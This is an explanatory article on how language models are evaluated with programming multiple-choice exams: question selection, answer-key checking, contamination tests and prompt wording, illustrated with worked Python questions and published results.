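# Evaluating language models on programming multiple-choice exams: prompts, answer extraction and the meaning of the score

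## What a programming multiple-choice exam is and how a language model takes one

A programming multiple-choice exam tests knowledge of programming with questions that each list a few possible answers. Universities and online course providers use such exams to grade students, and certification bodies use them to award credentials. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given them to language models, the text-predicting programs behind services such as ChatGPT, and reported the share of questions that a model answers correctly. That share depends on the model, but also on which questions the researchers chose, how they worded the request, how they identified the answer in the model's reply and how they counted correct answers.

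### The parts and kinds of questions

A question opens with a *stem*, the text that poses the problem, often with a few lines of code. The *options* are the possible answers listed under the stem, each with an option label such as A, B, C or D. The wrong options are *distractors*, which the question writer words to seem plausible, ideally to someone with a common misunderstanding. A separate *answer key* lists the correct option for each question.

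Several early studies of language models on such exams use the same 530 questions, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University collected by hand from three Python courses. Python Essentials 1 and 2 supplied 149 and 148 questions, and a more practical course supplied the other 233. Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) sorted the questions into six kinds in *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code*. The counts below come from a follow-up on the same questions, *From GPT-3 to GPT-4* (2023), by Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues.

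| Kind | Task for the test taker | Example, with its answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false | Judge a single statement | `2 + 2 != 2 * 2` (false) | 48 |
| Identify the true or false statement | Pick the option or options that are true, or that are false | Which statement holds after `nums = []`, `vals = nums[:]` and `vals.append(1)`? (`vals` is longer than `nums`) | 70 |
| Finish the statement | Complete a sentence | The `**` operator … (performs exponentiation) | 83 |
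| Predict the output | Work out what a snippet prints | A loop inserts 1, 2 and 3 in turn at the front of an empty list, then prints it (`[3, 2, 1]`) | 110 |
| Fill in the blank | Supply a missing piece of code | `return ____`, in a function that tests whether `num` is negative (`num < 0`) | 13 |
| Other | Anything else | What is `palindromes[1]` if the list is `['pop', 'noon', 'madam']`? (`'noon'`) | 206 |

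Savelka and colleagues sorted the questions by their wording, using simple pattern matching and then correcting the results by hand, so a question's category is a poor guide to the skill it requires. One question under "other" gives two nested loops and asks how many times they print the letter X. The outer loop runs six times and the inner one four, so the answer is 24. Finding it takes the same work as predicting an output. They acknowledge the similarity but put the question under "other" because it does not ask for the output directly.

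*From GPT-3 to GPT-4* also separates questions with code from questions without. A question counts as having code if at least one full line of its stem is code, or if its options are code expressions; a function name in the middle of an English sentence is not enough. Of the 530 questions, 358 have code, and models did worse on those. Some questions require selecting more than one option, and others ask which statement is false.

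### One question, worked through

The following question from *From GPT-3 to GPT-4* will serve as an example at each later step. The stem asks what this snippet prints if the user enters 2 and then 4:

```python
x = int(input())   # the user enters 2
y = int(input())   # the user enters 4

x = x // y
y = y // x

print(y)
```

Option A is that the code causes a runtime error. Options B, C and D are 2.0, 8.0 and 4.0.

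Answering this question takes *code tracing*, which means working out by hand what the program does, line by line. In Python, `//` is floor division, which divides and rounds down to a whole number. Two divided by four is a half, which rounds down to 0, so `x` is 0 after the first division. The next line divides 4 by 0, so Python raises an error and stops before it reaches `print(y)`. The correct option is A.

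Two of the distractors match recognisable mistakes. Someone who reads `//` as ordinary division gets 0.5 for `x`, then calculates 4 / 0.5 and chooses option C, 8.0. Someone who forgets that `x` has changed divides 4 by the original 2 and chooses option B. Option D is just the number the user typed for `y`, with a decimal point.

That decimal point is a weakness in the question. Floor division of one whole number by another gives a whole number, so if this code ran to the end, it would print something like `2`, not `2.0`. A test taker who knows this can rule out B, C and D without tracing the code, and choose A without knowing why the program fails. A correct answer is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of code tracing than it seems.

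Savelka and colleagues took the question from those that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from late 2022, got wrong and its successor, GPT-4, got right. Many of these questions involved variables that change value partway through the code, as `x` does here.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks of text that are often short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of its reply or the reply reaches the researcher's length limit. Savelka and colleagues set the limit at 500 tokens.

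A setting called *temperature* controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. At a higher temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a token at random with those probabilities. Suppose a model is about to name an option for the example question and gives A a probability of 0.5, C 0.4, and B and D 0.05 each. At temperature 0 it answers A every time. At temperature 1 it answers A in 50% of runs and C in 40%; at temperature 0.5 the share of A rises to about 60%. Above temperature 0, the same model can therefore get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Savelka and colleagues used temperature 0 to make the results easier to reproduce.

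Language models come in three types that matter for exams:

- A *completion model* continues a given text and has no separate user and assistant turns. To get an answer out of one, a researcher writes a text whose natural continuation is the answer. The Carnegie Mellon group's prompt for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 ended with the words "The correct answer:".
- A *chat model* has had further training to reply to messages in a conversation. GPT-4 is one, and the group sent it a standing instruction followed by each question as a user's message.
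- A *reasoning model* is a chat model trained to write out a long train of thought before its final answer. None of the models in the Carnegie Mellon studies was of this type.

Intermediate steps written before an answer are called *chain of thought*, and a researcher can ask an ordinary chat model for them too. They matter because each new token depends on all the text before it. A model that must reply with a letter at once has to get from the code to "A" without writing anything down. If it first writes that `x` is now 0, that value is already in the text when it reaches the second division. The group's instruction to GPT-4 not to explain its answers ruled this out. Savelka and colleagues knew that another team had raised accuracy by 1–3% on school-subject questions by having models explain their answers, and they called the approach promising but left it for later work.

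A prompt can also include solved example questions to show the model how to answer. A prompt with such examples is called *few-shot*, and one without them is called *zero-shot*. The group's prompt for GPT-4 contained one example, a solved question about which Python function displays text in the terminal. The prompt for the two older models contained none, so comparing GPT-4 with them also compares their prompts.

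### From question to score

With these pieces in place, an evaluation runs as follows.

1. The researcher takes a question from the set, say the one with the two divisions.
2. A script inserts the stem and the options into a *prompt template*, a fixed text that is the same for every question. The result is the prompt.
3. The model produces a reply, such as "A. the code will cause a runtime error".
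4. *Answer extraction* turns the reply into one chosen option. Here it yields A.
5. The script compares the chosen option with the answer key. They match, so the model gets the mark.
6. After the last question, the script divides the number of correct answers by the number of questions. The result is the *accuracy*.

Savelka and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 446 of 530 questions correctly (84.1%), although their figures for the three courses add up to 448. Where a question had several correct options, the model had to name all of them, and a partly correct answer earned nothing.

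A change at any step in this chain can affect the final score, sometimes for reasons readers can't reconstruct. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 301 of 530 questions correctly, or 56.8%. The paper that introduced the six kinds of question reports 342 correct answers from the same model, or 64.5%. Both papers describe the same questions, prompt template and temperature, and nothing in the described procedure explains the 41 extra correct answers.

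A model can also lose marks in this chain on questions it has worked out correctly. Suppose it replies to the example question, "`x` becomes 0, so the second division raises a ZeroDivisionError." This is correct but contains no option label, so a script that searches for one finds nothing. This is a *parse failure*, and the model loses the mark if the script treats it as a wrong answer. Or suppose the model replies, "C would be right for ordinary division, but `//` rounds down, so the answer is A." A script that takes the first label it finds will record C. A teacher would give the mark for either reply. A long chain of thought can also hit the length limit just before the answer.

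In a more puzzling case, every step of the chain works and the model still picks the wrong option about code that it can explain. Savelka and colleagues gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, a short program that asks the user for a value, converts it to a whole number, divides it by the number of characters typed and prints the result. If a division by zero occurs, the program prints "Very bad input..." instead. The question was what the program prints if the user enters 0. The text "0" is one character long, so the program divides 0 by 1 and prints 0.0. ChatGPT chose "Very bad input...", yet it described the division correctly when asked to explain the program line by line, and it wrote a correct version of the program from a description in English.

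Savelka and colleagues point out that a student who could do both of those things would very probably get the question right. This is a single anecdote, and in *From GPT-3 to GPT-4* the same group found that GPT-4 managed all three tasks. Still, it is a reason not to interpret a model's wrong answer the way a teacher interprets a student's. The answer "Very bad input..." would suggest that a student does not understand the program, but ChatGPT could explain the program despite giving that answer.

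### Two purposes

People give programming exams to language models for two purposes, and the right way to run the exam depends on the purpose.

One reason to give a model an exam is to find out whether students could pass a course by handing it the questions. Savelka and colleagues tested this by grading OpenAI's text-davinci-003 under each course's own rules. Python Essentials 1 requires at least 70% on each of five tests. The model scored 9 out of 10 on the first but fell short on the other four, with 17 out of 35 on the final one. In Python Essentials 2 it passed three of the four module tests but failed the final test with 26 out of 40. The third course also has programming projects, on which students get automatic feedback and may try again, so the researchers let the model try again too. It finished with 67.3%, below the 75% it needed. By August 2023 GPT-4 was correctly answering between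 79% and 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions in each course, and the group concluded in *From GPT-3 to GPT-4* that students could now get passing scores with no effort.

The other purpose is to measure a wider ability, such as understanding code, by using the exam as a sample of it. Models have moved far beyond introductory Python since 2023. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real work from the group.

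Different practical problems matter for the two purposes. If the exam questions were in the model's training data, the score may reflect memory alone, which can ruin the result for someone measuring ability. This doesn't matter to a teacher worried about cheating, because a student who copies a memorised answer still gets the mark. Similarly, if a reply explains the error but never mentions the letter A, a cheating student will read it and tick A, but a researcher whose script records it as a wrong answer will underestimate the model.

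## Selecting the questions, checking the answer key and testing for prior exposure

A teacher who wants to know whether a model could pass a course can use the course's own questions, but measuring a wider ability requires finding or building a set. The score then reflects only the parts of programming that the set covers. It also depends on whether the answer key contains mistakes and whether the questions were in the model's training data.

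### Four question sets

The 530 Python questions from Carnegie Mellon are one of four sets that show how researchers select questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) uses old exams from Tel Aviv University. *CodeMMLU* (Manh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) combines quiz questions from the web with existing coding problems turned into multiple-choice questions. *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments* (Raihan, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) presents CSEPrompts 2.0, which has 100 multiple-choice questions and 219 programming tasks.

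| Set | Size | Source of the questions | Source of the key | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 530 | Three Python courses (149, 148 and 233) | The courses | Other languages, advanced algorithms |
| Tel Aviv | 883 collected, 552 with solutions, 200 tested | 57 data structures exams, 2001–2018 | Exam solutions | Language features, libraries, everyday programming |
| CodeMMLU | 19,912 | Tutorial sites, a web archive and four collections of code | The websites, or running the code | Coding tasks in languages other than Python, Java and C++ |
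| CSEPrompts 2.0 | 100 | Five online Python courses | The course platforms | Anything beyond a first course in Python |

*Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports results by course for the 530 Python questions, of which 236 come from practice quizzes and 294 from graded tests. The researchers considered the test questions in Python Essentials 1 considerably harder than the quiz questions, so a single accuracy over all 530 depends partly on the proportion of each.

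Gabay and colleagues dropped the 331 of the 883 Tel Aviv questions that had no solution, set aside 175 open questions, and drew 200 at random from the remaining 377. Most of those 377 ask students to choose an option and briefly justify it, but the researchers graded the models on the choice alone. GPT-4 had translated the questions and the answers separately from Hebrew, and the researchers then briefly checked the translations by hand. A translation that confused "at most" with "at least" could make the keyed option wrong, and running code would not expose that error in a question about theory.

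Published descriptions of question sets also contain inconsistencies. CodeMMLU's counts by subject add up to 20,281, which is 369 more than its stated total. Savelka and colleagues give the number of Carnegie Mellon questions with code as 323 in one table and 358 in another. Raihan and colleagues describe their questions as having 5 to 10 options and one correct answer, but their sample question has three options and their prompt allows the model to pick "one or multiple correct answers". Anyone reusing a set should count the questions and options in the actual file and publish the list of questions used.

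### How CodeMMLU's makers filtered their questions

More than half of CodeMMLU consists of knowledge questions from W3Schools and GeeksforGeeks, two tutorial sites, and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Manh and colleagues first removed questions that relied on images or links. Three language models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B) then rated each remaining question for completeness, for coherence and clarity, and for relevance to coding. The researchers applied a threshold of 4 to the average rating on each criterion, which removed about a quarter of the raw data. They also removed near-duplicates and read 100 questions per subject to check the filter.

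None of the three criteria concerns the answer key. One CodeMMLU question asks what the conversion of a primitive value, such as a plain integer, into an object of its wrapper class is called. The key gives "Autoboxing", but "Boxing" is also an option. In Java, autoboxing is the automatic version of this conversion, and the question does not say that the conversion is automatic. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it made this point, chose "Boxing" and was marked wrong. The question is complete, clear and relevant to coding, so these criteria give no reason to remove it.

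For the coding tasks, Manh and colleagues could check options by running them. They started from four collections:

- HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python problems, supplied code completion questions.
- QuixBugs, a set of small programs with bugs, supplied repair questions.
- LeetCode, a site for practising interview problems, supplied fill-in-the-blank questions.
- CodeNet, IBM's collection of submitted programs, supplied questions about what happens when a program runs.

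For the first three tasks, language models wrote the distractors. The researchers inserted each distractor into the program, ran it against test cases, and kept it if it ran and passed fewer than half of them. For the CodeNet questions they took the correct answer from running the program and drew distractors at random from common outcomes, such as "Runtime Error" and "Time Limit Exceeded". (The second of these depends on the time limit and the machine as well as on the program.)

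It may seem careless to accept a distractor that passes some tests, but a program that fails even one valid test is wrong. The trouble with the threshold is that it throws out the near misses. Take the Carnegie Mellon question about a function that returns `True` only for negative numbers, and suppose the tests use −5, −1, 0, 3 and 7:

| Option | Tests passed | CodeMMLU's rule |
|---|---|---|
| `not (num > 0)` | 4 of 5 | Reject |
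| `num > 0` | 1 of 5 | Keep as a distractor |
| `num <= 0` | 4 of 5 | Reject |
| `num < 0` | 5 of 5 | Correct option |

The rule rejects the two options that a test taker who forgets about zero might choose, and keeps the one that is backwards in nearly every case. This protects the answer key well, but it can make the questions easier than a careful teacher would make them.

### Questions written by a language model

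A language model can also write whole questions. Doughty, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Study of AI-Generated (GPT-4) and Human-crafted MCQs*, gave GPT-4 descriptions of six Python courses and 246 learning objectives. GPT-4 wrote 651 questions with three options each, which they compared with 449 human-written questions from the three courses that supplied the Carnegie Mellon set. Six instructors and seven students, all co-authors, tried to answer the questions before rating them.

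Of the questions GPT-4 wrote, 4.9% (roughly 32) had more than one correct option, compared with 1.1% (roughly 5) of the human-written ones. GPT-4's questions also gave the answer away more often. Still, 81.7% of them passed every check, so a teacher would have to repair or discard fewer than one in five.

The generated questions matched the learning objectives better, with 4.8% not relating to their objective at all, compared with 12.0% of the human-written ones. The comparison favored GPT-4, because it wrote its questions for those objectives, while the researchers matched the human-written questions to objectives afterwards. The generated questions may also have been easier. Instructors answered 80.1% of them correctly and 76.3% of the human-written ones, though they had not been asked to try hard. These results are for a GPT-4 model from June 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence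 of what current models would write.

One generated question shows why checking an answer key requires running the code as well as reading it. The task is to turn the string `"Hello, World!"` into a list of its words in reverse order. Option A splits the string into words and reverses the list. Option B reverses the whole string and then splits it. Option C splits the string and takes the list backwards with `[::-1]`. GPT-4 marked only A as correct, and Doughty and colleagues responded that all three options work. When run, A and C give `['World!', 'Hello,']`, but B gives `['!dlroW', ',olleH']`, with the letters reversed too. The correct options are therefore A and C, so both GPT-4's key and the human correction were wrong.

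### Checking the answer key

A check that would have caught these errors goes as follows.

1. Write down which version of the language and its libraries the question assumes. If the source gives none, the date of the course usually narrows it down.
2. Run the code with the inputs in the stem and compare the result with the key. Take the code from the file that the script will send to the model, because copying may have changed it.
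3. If the options are code, run every one of them. Exactly one should do what the stem asks. Pick inputs that separate the options; for the negative-number function, that means including zero.
4. If there is nothing to run, ask someone who knows the subject to answer without seeing the key, and then to make the best case for each other option.
5. Compare indentation and symbols with the original, including in questions whose code runs without trouble.
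6. Correct or remove faulty questions for every model alike, and record each change.

The version matters more than one might expect. Here is the running example with ordinary division, `/`, in place of floor division:

```python
x = int(input())   # the user enters 2
y = int(input())   # the user enters 4

x = x / y
y = y / x

print(y)
```

In Python 3, `x` becomes 0.5 and the program prints 8.0, so the correct answer is option C. In Python 2, `/` between two whole numbers rounds down, so `x` becomes 0, the next line divides by zero, and the correct answer is option A, a runtime error. Support for Python 2 ended in 2020, but old quizzes stay online. Libraries also change. Version 2.0 of pandas, a data analysis library, removed the `append` method for its tables in 2023, so code that uses it in older questions now produces an error.

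A second defensible option is harder to find, because the code's behavior may match the key exactly. GPT-4 missed 67 of the 358 Carnegie Mellon questions with code. Savelka and colleagues read its full answers, sometimes queried it again with a different prompt, and attributed 13 of the misses to ambiguous questions. One question was which line would load a file into a pandas table with the month column as its index. The keyed line loads the table and stores it in a variable, `df`. GPT-4 chose an otherwise identical line that does not store the result, and its explanation was that the question required only loading. Savelka and colleagues thought the keyed option was better but wrote that they might have given a student the point for that explanation. Accepting GPT-4's answer on all 13 questions would raise its accuracy on questions with code from 81.3% to 84.9%.

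A quick way to find bad questions is to have a strong model answer the whole set, then read every question where it disagrees with the key. If a researcher reviews only the answers marked wrong for one model, however, the method is biased, because corrections can only raise that model's score. The review also misses questions where the model and the key share a mistake. Using several models and checking a random sample of the answers marked correct reduces both problems.

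Copying errors can break a program or change what it does. In the question where a loop inserts 1, 2 and 3 at the front of a list, losing the indentation under the `for` line makes Python reject the code, so none of the four options is right any more. Curly quotation marks from a PDF also break the code. If the final `print` line is indented by mistake, the program still runs, but it prints three lists instead of one. If a web page treats asterisks as formatting, `2 ** 3` can turn into `2 * 3`, which changes the answer from 8 to 6. Manh and colleagues used software to strip unwanted HTML tags from their collected questions. This step needs particular care with questions about HTML, where the tag may be the answer.

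### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that 5% of the entries in an answer key are wrong, each listing a single incorrect option. A model that always picks the correct option would lose the mark on all of those questions and score 95%. It would lose 10 marks on the 200 Tel Aviv questions and nearly 1,000 on CodeMMLU.

An imperfect model sometimes gains from a wrong key, when its own mistake happens to match it. Let *a* be the share of questions the model really answers correctly, *e* the share of wrong keys, and *p* the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. If wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard questions, then

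score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*) × *e* × *p*

With four options and evenly spread mistakes, *p* is 1/3. A model that really answers 80% of questions correctly then scores 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 1/3, or about 76.3%. It loses 3.7 points where a perfect model loses 5, so wrong keys slightly shrink the differences between models' scores. Ambiguous questions lower scores less. If 5% of questions have two equally defensible options and a perfect model chooses between them at random, it scores 97.5%.

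If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that scores 98% must have matched some of those wrong answers. Either it makes the same mistakes as the question writer or it was previously exposed to the key.

### Testing for prior exposure: dates and verbatim completion

*Prior exposure*, also called contamination, means that the test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data. The safest protection is to use questions written after the model's training cutoff, a date that developers often publish. A recent exam may still contain older questions, because teachers reuse them. In a comparison of several models, the questions must be newer than the latest cutoff. If older questions of similar difficulty are also available, lower accuracy on the new ones suggests that the model had seen the older ones in training.

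The dates of the four sets give little assurance that the models hadn't already seen the questions. The Tel Aviv exams all predate the models that took them, although those models are unlikely to have seen the exact English wording because the exams were translated. About 61% of CodeMMLU's knowledge questions come from Common Crawl snapshots of 2021 to 2024, and developers commonly train models on Common Crawl. Savelka and colleagues were "reasonably sure" that GPT-4 had not seen the Carnegie Mellon questions because no public dataset contained them, but this is a weak reason, since training data also comes from ordinary web pages. Doughty and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, describe scraping their human-written questions for the same three courses from the internet. Some of those pages may have required a login, so the scraping doesn't prove that GPT-4 had seen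 the questions.

A verbatim-completion test checks directly for memorization by giving the model the beginning of a question and seeing whether it continues with the exact original text. Where the excerpt ends matters, because a model can guess some continuations without having seen the question. In the running example, a model given `x = x // y` might guess that `y = y // x` comes next, but nothing in the code determines that the options after "runtime error" are 2.0, 8.0 and 4.0, in that order. A model that reproduces that list has very probably seen the question. Failure to reproduce it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the question, because a model can remember an answer without remembering the wording.

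Manh and colleagues ran an automated version of this test on CodeMMLU. They joined each question to its answer, picked starting points spread through the text, and had the model predict the next five tokens from each. The *5-gram accuracy* is the share of these predictions that match the text exactly. Across four open models, it ranged from 6.5% to 14.2% on CodeMMLU, from 13.1% to 17.0% on CodeApex and from 22.2% to 28.2% on CodeScope, the latter two also being coding benchmarks.

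They also measured *perplexity*, which describes how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If it gave every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. Low perplexity can be a sign of memorised text. All four models had their highest perplexity on CodeMMLU, but the size of the gap varied widely. Mistral 7B's perplexity was 16.3 on CodeMMLU, against 16.1 on CodeApex, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite's was 1,419, against 12.

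Manh and colleagues conclude that these margins reinforce CodeMMLU's reliability. The results suggest that the four models had memorised less of its wording than of the other two benchmarks, but they don't show that the models had never seen any of it. Perplexity also depends on the kind of text and its formatting, and 1,419 is so high that something odd in the text probably contributed. Averages over the whole set can hide a group of well-known questions, so it would help to report the web questions separately from those with newly written distractors. Turning HumanEval into multiple-choice questions doesn't remove the risk, because the correct option is still the published solution, which a model may recognise. The results for four open models also don't carry over to GPT-4o or Claude.

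*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) uses negative log-likelihood, the quantity that perplexity averages, as a more sensitive sign of memorisation than 5-gram accuracy. Because the scale of negative log-likelihood differs between models, the paper ranks items within each model instead of comparing raw values. An examiner could rank exam questions the same way to pick out those that a particular model may have memorised.

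### Changing the question and recomputing the key

The remaining test is to change the constants or inputs in a question, run the code to get the new correct answer, and check whether the model still answers correctly. In the running example, new distractors can be made by applying the mistakes behind options B and C to the changed question.

| Inputs | Correct result | With ordinary division | With the original `x` |
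|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 (original) | Runtime error | 8.0 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | Runtime error | 16.0 | 4 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

With inputs 10 and 4, floor division makes `x` equal to 2, and 4 // 2 is 2. The altered question could offer "runtime error", 0, 1.6 and 2, with 2 as the correct option. A model that has memorised "runtime error" for this snippet will get the altered question wrong. With inputs 1 and 4, the memorised answer would still be right, so changing the numbers without changing the answer is a poor test of memory.

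A wrong answer to one altered question doesn't prove prior exposure, since the model may just have made a mistake. The test needs many pairs of original and altered questions, which software can produce. In *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), researchers had a language model rename variables, restructure the code and change constants and inputs. They ran the altered code and used the recorded values as the correct answers, so the key did not depend on a model's guess. They rejected any altered test that failed to run or that called the code's functions in a different order.

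*Trace2ST* (2026) tested whether a model was relying on recall when it reconstructed industrial control programs from records of their inputs and outputs. The researchers made one deliberate change to the behaviour of each of ten programs, but kept the original names to prompt recall. A model working from memory would have rebuilt the original program and failed to match the new behaviour. The researchers ruled out recall based on this and a second experiment.

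Researchers can most easily judge whether altered questions expose memorisation when they know a model has seen the originals. For *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of security flaws in the Rust language, researchers deliberately trained three small open models on the test set. This inflated the models' scores for locating the faulty lines, and altering the programs cut that inflation by up to 71.2 points. But the two contaminated Qwen models still detected flaws accurately in the altered programs. Altering questions can therefore remove the benefit of memorisation from one score while leaving another high.

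Exposure is usually unknown for commercial models, and their results are harder to interpret. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) generated ten new inputs for each of 684 functions from CRUXEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts the output of short Python functions without answer options. They ran the code to get the correct outputs.

| Model | Accuracy on original inputs | Accuracy on changed inputs | Functions with all ten changed inputs correct |
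|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 97.2% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro look identical on the original benchmark, but when the inputs are changed, GPT-5.2 falls by almost 20 points and Gemini 3 Pro does not fall at all. The scores of the eleven open models in the study changed by less than 3 points in either direction. GPT-5.2 also dropped to about 76% on the original inputs when only the variable names were replaced with unrelated ones, which leaves every correct answer the same.

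We would expect this pattern from a model that had memorised part of the benchmark. But the gap disappeared when Spiess and colleagues used a prompt that also told the model to track data types and possible errors. GPT-5.2 then scored 76.2% on the original inputs and 76.0% on the changed ones. In about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, it now wrongly predicted an error, and the researchers could not explain the rest of the decline. The benchmark's published prompt may help the model recall published answers, or GPT-5.2 may just be sensitive to wording. Testing the original prompt on questions written after the model's cutoff could help distinguish these explanations. Memory would give no advantage on those questions over their altered versions, but a general weakness with changed wording or inputs could still produce a gap.

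## Writing the prompt for completion, chat and reasoning models

GPT-5.2 scored lower on CRUXEval under a second prompt, which shows how much the wording around a question can matter. Even with a clean question set and a sound answer key, a researcher must still choose what text to put around each question, whether to let the model reason before it answers, what form of answer to request and which settings to use. These choices can change the score, and some of them depend on the type of model.

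### The running example for a completion model

Here is the running example in the template that Savelka and colleagues used for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, with the preamble shortened:

```text
I am a highly intelligent bot that can easily handle answering
multiple-choice questions [...]. Given a question and choices I
can always pick the right ones.
```

Question: What does this snippet print?

x = int(input())   # the user enters 2
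y = int(input())   # the user enters 4

x = x // y
y = y // x

print(y)

Choices:
A. The code causes a runtime error
B. 2.0
C. 8.0
D. 4.0

The correct answer:
```

The flattering preamble, which Savelka and colleagues adapted from an OpenAI example, is meant to make a correct answer more likely. A completion model has learned to continue both good and bad text, and it is more likely to answer correctly when the document opens with a reliable expert than when it opens like a post from a confused beginner. Savelka and colleagues left the effects of tuning the prompt for later work, so their results don't show how much the preamble helped.

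The script puts the stem after "Question:" and the options after "Choices:", each on its own line behind a capital letter. The last line matters most because an option label is a natural next token after "The correct answer:", whereas a prompt that stopped at the last option, "4.0", might lead the model to add an option E. There should be no space after the final colon. Many models have tokens that combine a space with the letter after it, so ending the prompt with a space makes the usual continuation less likely.

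A completion model also has no turn to end, so it may write "A" and then continue with a new question. The script should cut the output at the next "Question:" or at the first line break after the answer.

### The same question for a chat model

Most chat models accept a *system message*, a standing instruction for the whole conversation, as well as messages from the user. For GPT-4, Savelka and colleagues moved the preamble into the system message, changed "I" to "you" and added that the model was not expected to explain its answers. The solved example about displaying text in the terminal came next, with the options `input`, `print`, `len` and `int` and the reply "B. print". This example contains hardly any programming and mainly shows that the reply should contain only a label and the text of the option.

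The user's message contains only the question and the options, under the same two headings as before. It ends at "D. 4.0" because a chat model is trained to reply when the user's message ends.

| Part of the prompt | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | First person | Second person, in the system message |
| Solved examples | None | One |
| Instruction about explanations | None | No explanation expected |
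| Question and options | Same text as the preamble | Separate user's message |
| Last line | "The correct answer:" | The last option |

The comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 therefore changed the model and the prompt at the same time. GPT-4 got about 20 percentage points more of the questions right, and the study can't show how much of that came from the solved example or from the new layout. (GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 received identical prompts, so the comparison between those two doesn't have this problem.)

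Separating the effect of the model from that of the prompt would take four runs, one for each model with each version of the prompt. GPT-4 can take the completion version as a single user message. To give GPT-3.5 the chat version, a script can join the system and user messages into one text and append "The correct answer:". If GPT-4 leads by a similar margin with both versions, the improvement comes from the model.

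CodeMMLU (Manh et al.) does the opposite and uses the same templates for every model. The templates are in the completion style. They introduce multiple-choice questions "(with answers)" and usually end in "Answer:". Using the same templates removes one difference between the models, but it can still be unfair because the wording may suit one model better than another. A reasonable compromise is to report each model's score both on a common prompt and on the prompt that worked best for it on a separate set of practice questions.

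### How far wording alone can move a score

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) gives some idea of how much the prompt could matter. It tested ten small open models, with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the same 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under several prompts. One prompt asked for only the letter of the correct option, another put the instruction before the question, another added three solved examples, and another had no instruction and ended with "The answer is:".

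Two of the benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU-Pro (academic subjects, with up to ten options), consist of multiple-choice questions that call for reasoning. For each model, Karmakar and Chatterjee subtracted the accuracy under the worst of these four prompts from the accuracy under the best. The median difference was about 10 points on ARC-Challenge (range 4.6 to 56.8) and 11 on MMLU-Pro (range 1.4 to 26). Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the prompt than smaller ones.

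Moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points when models classified short texts such as film reviews, but changed it by at most about 6 points on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The effect may be smaller on exam questions because a question followed by four options makes the task obvious, but Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test this explanation.

These were not programming questions, and the models were far weaker than the best ones of 2026. A typical difference of 10 points suggests that GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was mostly real, but that its exact size means little. The fall in GPT-5.2's score suggests that stronger models may still have this problem, although memorised answers to the published prompt may explain part of the fall. The practical remedy is to write three or more reasonable versions of the prompt before seeing any results, run all of them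 and report every score. Picking the best version afterwards, based on the exam questions themselves, inflates the result.

### The same question for a reasoning model

A reasoning model needs less help. This is one possible message, with the stem and options from the running example underneath:

```text
Answer this multiple-choice question about Python 3. Exactly one
option is correct. Work out the answer without running any code.
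Finish with a line of the form "Answer: X", where X is the label
of the option you choose.
```

The version number matters for questions like the one with ordinary division, which has a different answer in Python 2. The second sentence specifies how many labels to give, the third forbids a tool that the model might otherwise use, and the last sets a definite pattern for the script to search for. The message omits the instruction to think step by step because the model has already learned to do that. It also omits the preamble about intelligence because this kind of training now largely serves the same purpose.

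With a reasoning model, an instruction to give only the answer affects only the visible reply. The model may still produce hundreds of tokens of reasoning before it writes "Answer: A", and many services hide this reasoning or show only a summary of it.

If a researcher tells a chat model and a reasoning model to reply with just a letter, the chat model answers at once, while the reasoning model can still work through the question first. This is a fair way to compare how many questions each product answers correctly, but a poor way to find out which model understands Python better, since the difference may come entirely from the extra reasoning. To limit the reasoning itself, a researcher has to use the service's own controls, where it offers any. These may be a choice of effort levels, a cap on reasoning tokens or a switch that turns reasoning off. The same model can get quite different scores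 at two effort levels, so the level belongs next to the model's name in every table.

### Solved examples

Manh and colleagues compared prompts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024. The few-shot prompt had one solved example for each kind of task. The chain-of-thought prompt had no example and ended with "Let's think step by step."

| CodeMMLU task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain of thought |
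|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries and frameworks | 87.0% | 79.3% | 37.1% |
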